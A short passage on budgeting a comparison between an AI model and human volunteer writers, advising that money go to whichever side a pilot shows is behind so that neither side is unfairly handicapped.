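Preparing the volunteers and getting the model's best work are the hardest steps to cut, because skimping on either favors the other side. A small pilot can show which step needs more money. If the AI is behind, the evaluator should spend it on getting better work from the model, since critics will say that the model never had a proper chance. If the volunteers are behind, the money is better spent on preparing them, giving them more time and recruiting more experienced writers than on another round of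 prompts.
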